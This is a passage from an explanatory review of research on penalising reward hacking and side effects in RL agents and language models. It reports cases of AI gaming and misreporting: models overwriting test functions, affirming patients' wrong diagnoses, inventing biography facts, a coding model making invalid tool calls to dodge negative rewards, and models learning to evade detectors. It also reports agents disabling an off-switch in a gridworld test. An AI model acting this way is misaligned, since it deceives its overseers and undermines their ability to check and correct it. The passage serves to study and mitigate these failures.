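The comparison doesn't include a well-tuned KL penalty. All these models trained with a KL strength of 0.005, but in a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores and improved the win rate. A well-tuned penalty might therefore have performed much better than the unchanged score in the table, so it is hard to tell how much PAR adds.

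Fu and colleagues then trained four models on about 43,000 examples from another dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, three models declined or collapsed when trained on unshaped rewards, and PAR prevented this. For Gemma2-9B, the win rate without PAR fell to zero. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, remained stable with or without PAR. PAR made less difference under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, which suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping the critic stable.

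As a small check, two of the paper's authors judged 200 pairs of responses from one PAR run. One preferred the trained model's response in 70% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. The two authors agreed on 78% of pairs.

PAR barely raised the peak win rate in training. Its main advantage is that the win rate stays near its peak for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. Under PAR, the reward also levels off while the win rate is still high, and developers can use this as a signal to stop.

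### Correcting a known bias towards length

When designers know of a fault in a reward, they can correct it directly. Reward models, for example, commonly prefer long responses. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that superficial traits such as length dominate when a reward model reduces complex preferences to one number, and that models learn to pad responses more easily than to reason better.

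A designer can subtract a small amount from the reward model's score for each token. If 300 tokens of padding raise that score by 0.5, a penalty of 0.001 per token leaves a gain of 0.2, while a penalty of 0.002 produces a loss of 0.1. The larger penalty also discourages a 300-token explanation that people find useful, if the explanation raises the score by the same 0.5.

In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, correcting for length did not keep responses short. Their PPO training included a length penalty, but responses still more than doubled in length when they left the score unchanged. They also tested ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model and trains only on quality. With ODIN, responses became four times as long and lost every comparison on AlpacaEval.

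### How much real improvement do these methods prevent?

A penalty for departing from a reference policy discourages both good and bad departures. In the pandemic task, the best such penalty achieved only 21% of the improvement that training on the intended reward made possible, compared with 86% in the insulin task. Reward repair, which uses comparisons to distinguish good changes from bad ones, eventually matched or beat such a penalty in tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

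The garden shows when a penalty can select the best behaviour. Under the original reward, the road returns 0, the detour 2 and the flowerbed route 6, and the reference policy always takes the road. Let D be the detour's distance from the reference policy and E the flowerbed route's. For the detour to come out ahead, the penalty weight λ must satisfy

λD < 2 and λ(E − D) > 4.

Such a weight exists only if E is more than three times D. If both routes are equally unfamiliar, the robot drives over the flowers when λ is low and stays on the road when λ is high.

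In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank a policy trained on the intended reward above both a safe policy that had stopped learning and a policy that exploited the reward. They checked this for each of ten training runs, using four gridworlds, two kinds of divergence and two ways of turning learned values into action probabilities. In nine of the 16 combinations, no weight achieved this ranking in any run.

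Only one gridworld had a suitable weight in all ten runs, and only with one way of choosing actions. In that gridworld, a shortcut is punished when a supervisor is present but not otherwise. No weight worked in any run of another gridworld, where a switch makes it profitable to deliver rocks instead of diamonds.

The calculation compares only three policies. An agent trained with the penalty might find a fourth that improves on the safe policy without exploiting the reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues' agent did with the tomatoes. The result therefore shows that these penalties often rule out the best policy, but not that they prevent all improvement.

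Bounded rewards have a similar drawback when a high score is deserved, because a response much better than the reference receives little more reward than a fairly good one. For Qwen3-4B under GRPO, where exploitation was not a serious problem, the final win rate was about 81% with PAR and 84% without it. PAR also needs a reward model that is reliable near the reference, because that is where the sigmoid preserves most of the incentive. In Fu and colleagues' tests, predicted preferences tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that.

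Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. The agent first learns to predict rewards from experience that contains no exploitation. When it later receives an unexpected reward, the algorithm simulates further training with and without the new experience. It discards the new experience if training on it would produce a policy with a lower return under the agent's current estimates. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward.

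In one gridworld, Opryshko and colleagues also tried giving the suspicious experiences a large negative reward instead of discarding them. This worked less well, because the simulated training then no longer showed what the agent would learn from similar experiences. Discarding also fails if the agent's estimates already give the exploit a high value, because the algorithm then accepts it. This could happen if the agent has learned from a badly shaped reward from the start.

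## Can one penalty serve many environments?

The methods described so far start from something specific to the task, such as a limit, a set of labels or a reference policy. Researchers have also designed penalties that they hoped to reuse across environments. One family penalises *side effects*, meaning any changes to the environment that the task doesn't require. Another uses a single learned model to detect harm across many text games.

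### What a broken vase costs the agent

Suppose an agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward covers only the crossing, the agent breaks the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same room, such as putting flowers in the vase. Their *future-task reward* therefore pays the agent for the tasks it could still do:

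extra reward = β D Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

Each possible future task is to reach a particular goal state, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach task i's goal state from its current state s. Vᵢ(s) is 1 if the agent is already in the goal state and 0 if it can never reach it. D is 1 when the episode ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much future tasks count.

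Suppose the agent can stand in ten places, the vase is either intact or broken, and each of the resulting 20 states is equally likely to be the next goal. Ignoring travel time, an agent that has left the vase intact can reach all 20, since it could still break the vase later. After breaking it, the agent can reach only the ten states with a broken vase. The sum falls from 1 to 0.5, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5β. If walking round the vase reduces the task reward by 2 points, the agent does so whenever β is above 4.

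An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This also protects the vase, but after one irreversible action the agent can no longer earn the reward, so the method gives it no reason to avoid further damage. With two vases, by contrast, the future-task sum falls to 0.5 when the agent breaks the first and to 0.25 when it breaks the second, so the agent still has a reason to spare the second.

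### Events the agent did not cause

The future-task reward causes a problem when something other than the agent changes the environment. In a test called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, no future task can involve the dish. Taking the dish off the belt keeps those tasks possible, so the reward encourages the agent to do so, although nobody wants it to. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

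They prevent it with a *baseline policy*, which represents what would happen by default, such as the agent doing nothing. Unlike a reference policy, it doesn't have to be acceptable, because it only serves to identify the changes that the agent didn't cause. In an environment without randomness, the value of each future task becomes

min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)),

where s′ is the state that the baseline policy would have reached by now. Suppose half of the possible goals involve the uneaten dish. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats it and the sum is 0.5. Taking the dish would raise the sum to 1 without a baseline, but with one it stays at 0.5. Breaking a vase still lowers the sum, because the vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing.

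Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. Random environments are harder. If a visitor knocks over the vase on 10% of visits, the agent should leave the visitor alone on those visits and avoid breaking the vase itself on the other 90%. This requires a baseline that reflects what the visitor does on each particular visit, which Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange outside a simulator.

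### Reachable states and attainable rewards

Two earlier penalties work in a similar way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's state s with a baseline state s′ and subtract β times

(1/n) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

from the reward. Here n is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the expected value of γᴺ for reaching state x from s. This *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. In deterministic environments, it creates the same incentives as the future-task reward with a baseline.

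*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, looks at rewards the agent could earn instead of states it could reach. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary rewards*, which can be random functions. The agent then trains on

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the original reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a. The argument for using random rewards is that a serious accident, such as spilling paint in a factory, gets in the way of many goals at once. Those goals probably include the one the designers failed to write down.

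AUP penalises gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could earn more under almost any reward by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

### Choosing the baseline

To measure change, a designer has to choose what to compare the agent's state with, and each of the obvious choices can go wrong.

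| Compare with | Possible fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent interferes with other changes | It takes the sushi off the belt |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
| The state if the agent had done nothing on this step | The agent ignores some delayed effects | It leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

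In the last example, an agent has to open the door to go to a shop. The agent can be penalised for opening the door if a model predicts that the vase will break, but it receives that penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase counts as what would happen anyway, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favoured comparing each action with doing nothing on that step. By 2020, they recommended comparing with never having acted, because of the door problem. To stop the agent from putting the rescued vase back, they proposed rewarding it for every state in which the vase is safe, instead of for rescuing it.

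Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A car on a winding road will crash if the agent does nothing. An agent that spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty under the single-step comparison, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving.

### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, including the one where the agent can push a box permanently into a corner. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards and the same weight, λ = 0.67, in all five. An AUP agent with a perfect model of the environment behaved as intended in every gridworld, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an agent without a penalty. A version that learned by trial and error failed only the shutdown test. Even five random rewards were enough to avoid side effects.

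The comparison is weak evidence about which way of measuring change is better, because the two penalties also used different baselines and only AUP penalised gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains too.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward by counting interference in the Sushi gridworld and side effects in four others. In two of those four, the agent collects coins and can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them.

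| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start failed when the task itself was irreversible, such as collecting coins that then disappear. The exact future-task reward with a baseline avoided every fault, but the computation was too large with three boxes. The neural network could handle three boxes, but its agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent without the extra reward.

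### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. The paper notes that penalties such as AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

Such a test needs a measure of side effects that works in many settings, which *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) observes is hard to define. SafeLife rewards tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells, and its side-effect score covers only green cells. The score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent.

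Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this game. The game has billions of states, which would make returns under completely random rewards too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with PPO trained on the original reward. They generally used four sets of eight levels for each task and trained five agents on each set.

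| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers chose AUP's settings on the first task and reused them on the other three, which is good evidence that the penalty can transfer between related tasks. But all four tasks belong to the same game, and the researchers trained agents for longer on the third task and had them practise on the first before training on the fourth. They also tested agents on the same levels used in training. The size of the reduction in side effects is also uncertain. In a second experiment on the first task, AUP with the same settings still caused just over half the side effects that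 PPO did.

A simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects more than AUP on the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. On the last task, where cells change even when the agent does nothing, the agent trained with this simpler penalty usually earned no reward.

SafeLife's creators speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of the best possible policies but not of learned ones. They suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn, which would explain why reward sometimes rose. If so, some of the damage earned no reward, and a better agent would have avoided it even without the penalty.

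### How researchers chose the weight

How large a penalty must be depends on the environment, as with any fixed penalty. In the 2018 tests of relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each gridworld. They kept the weight that gave the best hidden performance score, but a designer wouldn't normally have that score.

Their 2020 rule is more practical because a designer can apply it using only the original reward. They again tried eight weights in each environment, but kept the highest one that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network.

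AUP's scaling makes its weight, λ, easier to interpret. When an episode ends, the agent can earn nothing more under any auxiliary reward, so the fraction in the formula equals 1. Reaching a goal worth 1 therefore gives the agent 1 − λ, and if λ is above 1, it never finishes. This limit doesn't depend on the auxiliary rewards but does vary with the task, since a goal worth 50 would raise it to 50. The SafeLife version drops the scaling and uses a weight of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

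### Changes that the task requires

A penalty on change also discourages useful changes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent making an omelette should break the eggs but not the vase, although both actions are irreversible. They argue that a penalty, unlike an absolute rule, lets the large reward for an omelette outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. The small gain from a shorter path would not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

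Whether this works depends on how the penalty combines several effects. Suppose the omelette earns 50 points and needs twelve eggs, and breaking any egg or the vase halves the number of states the agent can reach. After twelve eggs, the future-task sum has fallen from 1 to 1/4,096, and breaking the vase lowers it by only another 1/8,192. The weight β can't be much above 50, or the agent would leave the eggs alone. At that weight, breaking the vase adds only about 0.006 points to the penalty, so the agent would break it even to save very little effort.

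AUP's scaling would help here if its auxiliary rewards were for reaching the same states. Breaking the vase would then halve what the agent could still do, however many eggs it had broken. With λ = 6, the penalty would be 36 points for the eggs, 6 for ending the episode, and 3 for breaking the vase. The agent would make the omelette and lose 2 points on a detour to avoid breaking the vase. For the agent to complete a task that needed 100 eggs for the same reward, λ would have to be below 1, which is too low to protect the vase.

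Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does its task. This gives the most cautious agent that still works, but when a task requires a lot of change, that agent may cause smaller side effects.

A designer can also penalise only losses, because penalising gains can hinder desirable changes, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. In their off-switch test, however, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Agents penalised for every change left it alone. The researchers also suggest using human feedback to learn which states matter most, but this would bring back some of the task-specific work.

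### Counting the effects on other people

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward an agent according to how well others can do afterwards. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γα₂ Σ P(V)V(s′),

where V(s′) is the return that someone else could expect from the final state s′, and P(V) is the probability that V describes that person's goals and abilities. The *caring coefficients*, α₁ and α₂, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's returns count.

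The test used a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares food and a second uses the kitchen next. The comparison method accounts for future tasks as if the first agent would do them itself. The table gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the second.

| Reward | Salad | Peanuts | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
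| Own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Others' future tasks | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut test, the next agent has an allergy. Only an agent that accounts for the allergy disinfects the kitchen instead of just cleaning it. In the cookie test, the first agent turns on the oven for the next, a helpful side effect that a penalty on all change would discourage.

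Another test resembles the delivery robot's problem. A neighbour loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through his garden, which lies on the shortest route for two agents. If the first agent's caring coefficient for the neighbour is 0, it walks through the garden. If the coefficient is 1, it walks round. If the coefficient is 10, it also gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces the second agent to take the longer route.

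The coefficient that sets how much an agent cares about others is hard to choose. In a building game, a small coefficient made the first agent return a key that the next one needed, with little loss of reward. A large coefficient made it carry so much material for the next agent that the two agents' average reward fell. In most tests, the designers also gave the agent the exact returns of whoever came next. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong estimates could lead to harm, that different people's rewards may not be on comparable scales, and that an agent might avoid finishing to escape the penalty.

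The formula counts only what happens after the agent has finished. An earlier preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for people who are active at the same time as the agent, such as someone who needs a tool the agent is carrying. This version adds a share of their expected reward at every step.

### One judge of harm for many text games

A general penalty could use a model of what people consider wrong instead of a measure of change, but testing such a model requires many environments. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that research teams rarely used the same tests. The teams usually compared their methods with agents that had no ethical training, not with each other's methods.

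*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduces a shared test built from 25 text adventure games by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Over six months, annotators read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marked morally relevant events, such as theft or murder, and rated their severity from 1 to 3. In expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions the games rewarded were immoral.

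These labels served only to evaluate the agents. The judge was a language model trained on a separate set of moral judgements. Each agent chose its actions using both the judge's output and the Q-values it had learned from the game's score. This method, which Hendrycks and colleagues call *policy shaping*, leaves the reward unchanged.

If a penalty lowers the reward for robbing a shop, the agent also learns that walking to the shop is worth less. If the judge only blocks the robbery, the agent may still walk there, because its Q-values still include the loot. The advantage of blocking is that a false alarm stops one action without distorting the values of the steps before it.

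Hendrycks and colleagues report that the judge significantly reduced immoral behaviour throughout training, while the agents still completed about as much of the games. Agents of the time usually got stuck early, so the researchers also started them at later points in each game, which more than tripled the number of different moral situations a standard agent met. A more capable agent would get further and might face more cases where harm raises the score, so the judge could lower its score by more.

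One judge can serve every game, but a designer still has to decide how confident it must be before it flags an action and how heavily to penalise flagged actions. Games that require some harm need more lenient settings.

### MACHIAVELLI and later work

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, also uses text games. It has 30 test games and measures thirteen kinds of ethical violation as well as the agent's power, including money and influence. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) steers agents at test time by changing how they choose actions. It considers the ten most common kinds of violation and uses only the ten games that cover the most kinds, so it doesn't test whether the method works in the other 20.

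Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine AUP's idea with a weight that adjusts itself while the agent is in use. Several overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, give each possible action a score. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The weight λ adjusts after each action much as a Lagrange multiplier does, with a target rate of violations as the limit, but it changes the choice of action and not the reward.

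On MACHIAVELLI, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward, and violation rates came close to the chosen targets. Designers no longer have to find a weight for each game, but they still choose the overseers, the target and the baseline action. Someone or something must also report each violation as it happens. The guarantee on the long-run violation rate holds only if falling back on the baseline action eventually prevents harm. Doing nothing would not meet that condition for the car on the winding road.

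## Does penalising misbehaviour work when the agent is a language model?

A language model that judges actions in text games can also judge another model's answers during training, so that developers can lower the reward for bad ones. Carmel and Katz used a decision tree in a similar way for small agents. For language models, the detector of bad answers is often a *judge*, another language model that reads and scores each answer. It can also be a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model being trained computes internally while it writes.

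### From a detector's score to the reward

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares three ways of using a detector's score. Developers can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every answer that scores above a threshold, subtract a penalty proportional to the score, or drop flagged answers so that the model learns nothing from them.

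The effect of a penalty depends on the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Wong and colleagues train with GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a programming problem. One is correct, two are wrong, and one cheats by interfering with the tests. The correct and cheating answers each earn 3.5, and the wrong answers each earn 0.5. The detector scores the cheating answer 0.8 and each of the others 0.2. The threshold is 0.5 and the penalty weight is 3. The table shows how far each reward is from the group's average.

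| Use of the detector | Cheating answer | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fixed penalty | −0.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Graded penalty | +0.15 | +1.95 | −1.05 |
| Flagged answer dropped | No effect | +2 | −1 |

The fixed penalty gives cheating the same reward as failing. The graded penalty still leaves the cheating answer's reward slightly above average, because it also lowers the honest answers' rewards. Dropping the cheating answer keeps the model from learning to cheat from it, but doesn't teach the model to avoid cheating.

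### Three tasks with faulty rewards

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer without writing out its reasoning first. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, in three environments.

| Task | Original reward | Undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Solve programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replaces the function that runs the tests |
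| Answer patients' questions | 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Accepts a patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Write a one-paragraph biography | Correctness, quality and twice the score for detail | Invents details |

All three rewards encourage the misbehaviour, at least in a weak model. Cheating on the tests earns the full reward on any problem. In the medical task, half of the patients suggest a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one, so a model that always agreed would earn an average reward of 0.75. A model that ignored the suggestions would need to answer about three in four questions correctly to match that, and before training the model answered about one in four correctly.

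The biography reward gives 1 point for detail when a paragraph contains at least 15 checkable claims, and its only fault is that this score counts double. A model trained without the doubling scored 0.37 for detail, 0.49 for correctness and 0.54 for quality, which would be worth about 1.8 under the faulty reward. The model trained on the faulty reward earned 2.4 by inventing facts.

### Simple penalties mostly failed

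The first detectors were a probe and a judge that had not been designed for the particular fault. The coding probe had been trained on other datasets to recognise deception. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, which was given a general description of reward hacking and of how the task was scored. Answers that scored above the detection threshold lost 3 points, the full reward for correct code.

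In the coding task, most runs still ended either in cheating, which Wong and colleagues define as more cheating answers than correct ones, or in a collapse in correct answers. With the test-function loophole closed, models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole. In the medical task, the simple probe penalty made no difference and the judge helped somewhat. In the biography task, neither made the model invent fewer facts.

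### Why random errors do less harm

The detectors were fairly accurate on labelled coding answers, where the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. Wong and colleagues compared them with artificial detectors, made by reversing a random share of the true labels. Artificial detectors with accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed cheating and preserved performance at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy.

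A 90% accurate detector can work if its errors are random, because honest attempts then earn more on average than cheating. A cheating answer earns 3.5 and loses 3 in nine cases out of ten, for an average of 0.8. When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average. False alarms on one attempt in ten reduce this by 0.3, to 1.25. Because the errors are random, no way of cheating is less likely to be caught than any other.

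A real detector's errors follow a pattern. If a detector always catches nine forms of cheating but always misses a tenth form, it also catches 90% of an even mixture of the ten, but answers of the tenth form always receive the full reward of 3.5. Training makes the answers with the highest reward more common, so the detector catches a shrinking share of the remaining cheating answers. A penalised model may therefore learn to evade the detector instead of stopping the behaviour, and a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

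The calculation doesn't explain everything. With a detector that is 70% accurate and makes errors at random, cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. If that detector did as well as the real ones, that may be partly because the real ones did badly.

### Weight and recall

The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for any fixed penalty in the coding task. Let *s* be the share of problems that the model solves honestly, *q* the share of cheating answers that the detector flags (its *recall*), and *f* the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. Let *w* be the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for correct code. Honest attempts pay better than cheating if

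w(q − f) > 1 − s.

A penalty at half weight would fail even with a perfect detector, unless the model solved more than half of the problems. Wong and colleagues tested weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 and found that low-weight penalties did not reduce cheating.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but produces more false alarms. The table shows the rule applied at full weight to detectors that Wong and colleagues tested on labelled answers before training.

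| Detector | Cheating answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Solve rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 1% | 88% |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 59% |
| Probe, low threshold | 88% | 40% | 52% |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4% | 37% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 4% | 36% |
| Judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11% | 27% |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 5% | 18% |

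The probe's low threshold makes it less accurate overall than the standard one (70% against 76%), but the higher recall outweighs the false alarms. Penalties with higher recall also suppressed more cheating in training. Across the settings, fewer runs ended in cheating when the average penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward at the start of training (a correlation of −0.65).

A penalty can also be too large, as it was for the robot that stayed in its depot. With a graded probe penalty at double weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every answer, so at double weight it can exceed the reward for solving the problem.

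### Stronger judges

Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B, although by this rule the two judges should work equally well. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy as training went on, which tests run before training could not measure.

Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Checking the results with a different judge might not help much either. In three runs, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

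A probe trained on the exact misbehaviour did much better than the general one. Wong and colleagues let the model learn to cheat in three runs, trained a probe on its answers, then restarted training with the probe. Cheating did not take over in any of the three repeats, and the probe also suppressed it in runs with seven new seeds. Like Carmel and Katz's method, this one requires developers to know what the misbehaviour looks like and to pay for extra runs. Wong and colleagues think the extra runs would probably be too expensive for most commercial training.

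### Easier problems

Training on easier problems can reduce cheating without a detector. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 programming problems on which the untrained model's average scores were 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a detector, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Among runs that ended in cheating, those on the easiest set solved about 4 percentage points more of the shared test problems.

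Easier problems weaken the signal from the first cheating answers. If a fifth of the answers in a group are correct, the average reward is 1.1, and a cheating answer, which always earns 3.5, is 2.4 above it. If half are correct, the average is 2 and the difference falls to 1.5. Honesty is still not the best policy, so easier problems might only delay the cheating. But when Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps, the results barely changed.

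### Dropping answers

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels only to drop answers, cheating still took over in four of ten runs. They removed every answer that replaced the test function and failed the real tests, but kept answers that replaced it and also solved the problem, because these didn't count as reward hacking. The kept answers earned full reward, which taught the model to replace the test function. A lower threshold can avoid this by also catching behaviour that is close to cheating.

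*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar problem with Composer, a commercial coding model that the code-editor company Cursor trained on users' reactions. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file. The developers at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If a failed task would have earned a reward of −1, an invalid call let the model avoid that penalty, because a discarded example earned nothing. The developers fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

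### What better designs achieved

Wong and colleagues then used what they had learned from coding to improve the detectors for the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge and dropped answers flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. The table compares the results with those of models that had no detector.

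| Task and detector | Simple penalty | Change in misbehaviour with the improved design | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points | None |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points | Total score fell from 1.46 to 1.36 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points | Total score fell from 1.46 to 1.25 |

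In the medical task, both improved designs reduced misbehaviour to the rate of a model trained on a sound reward. The probe did this by flagging answers very freely, which raised its recall from 18% to 75% but meant that it also flagged 48% of acceptable answers in tests. Dropping flagged answers suits a detector with many false alarms, because dropping an acceptable answer only wastes it, while penalising it would teach the model something wrong.

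The biography probe did worse because it caught only about 30% of the invented biographies during training, compared with 68% in earlier tests. Easier prompts and dropped answers slightly worsened its results, so not all the lessons from coding carried over. For the judge, the lower threshold and the stronger model mattered most.

The total score for biographies counts correctness, detail and quality equally, which obscures both the harm and the benefit. The model that invented the most information had the highest total score.

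| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Sound reward | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Faulty reward | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Faulty reward, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Faulty reward, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Correctness is the share of claims supported by the opening of a Wikipedia article, so an unsupported claim may still be true. With the faulty reward, a typical biography had about 14 claims, of which one or two were supported. The improved judge stopped the padding, but correctness rose by only 0.09 over the untrained model. A sound reward produced about three times that gain, so fixing the weight on detail would have been far better than penalising the padding it caused.

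Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. The medical judge looks like an exception, since they report complete removal and no loss of performance there. They may mean that no method achieved this in all three tasks. They warn that detectors can't replace careful design of the task and its reward. The faults they studied were known in advance and easy to label, and they tested one small model, so the results may not hold for larger models with faults that nobody has identified.

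A stronger KL penalty needs no such knowledge. But in a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), it suppressed cheating largely by preventing useful learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

### Penalties written during training

Developers who don't know the faults beforehand can look for them while the model trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this search with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores from a reward model. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one description to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

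reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed behaviours in the response.

A response with three of the behaviours loses 1.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

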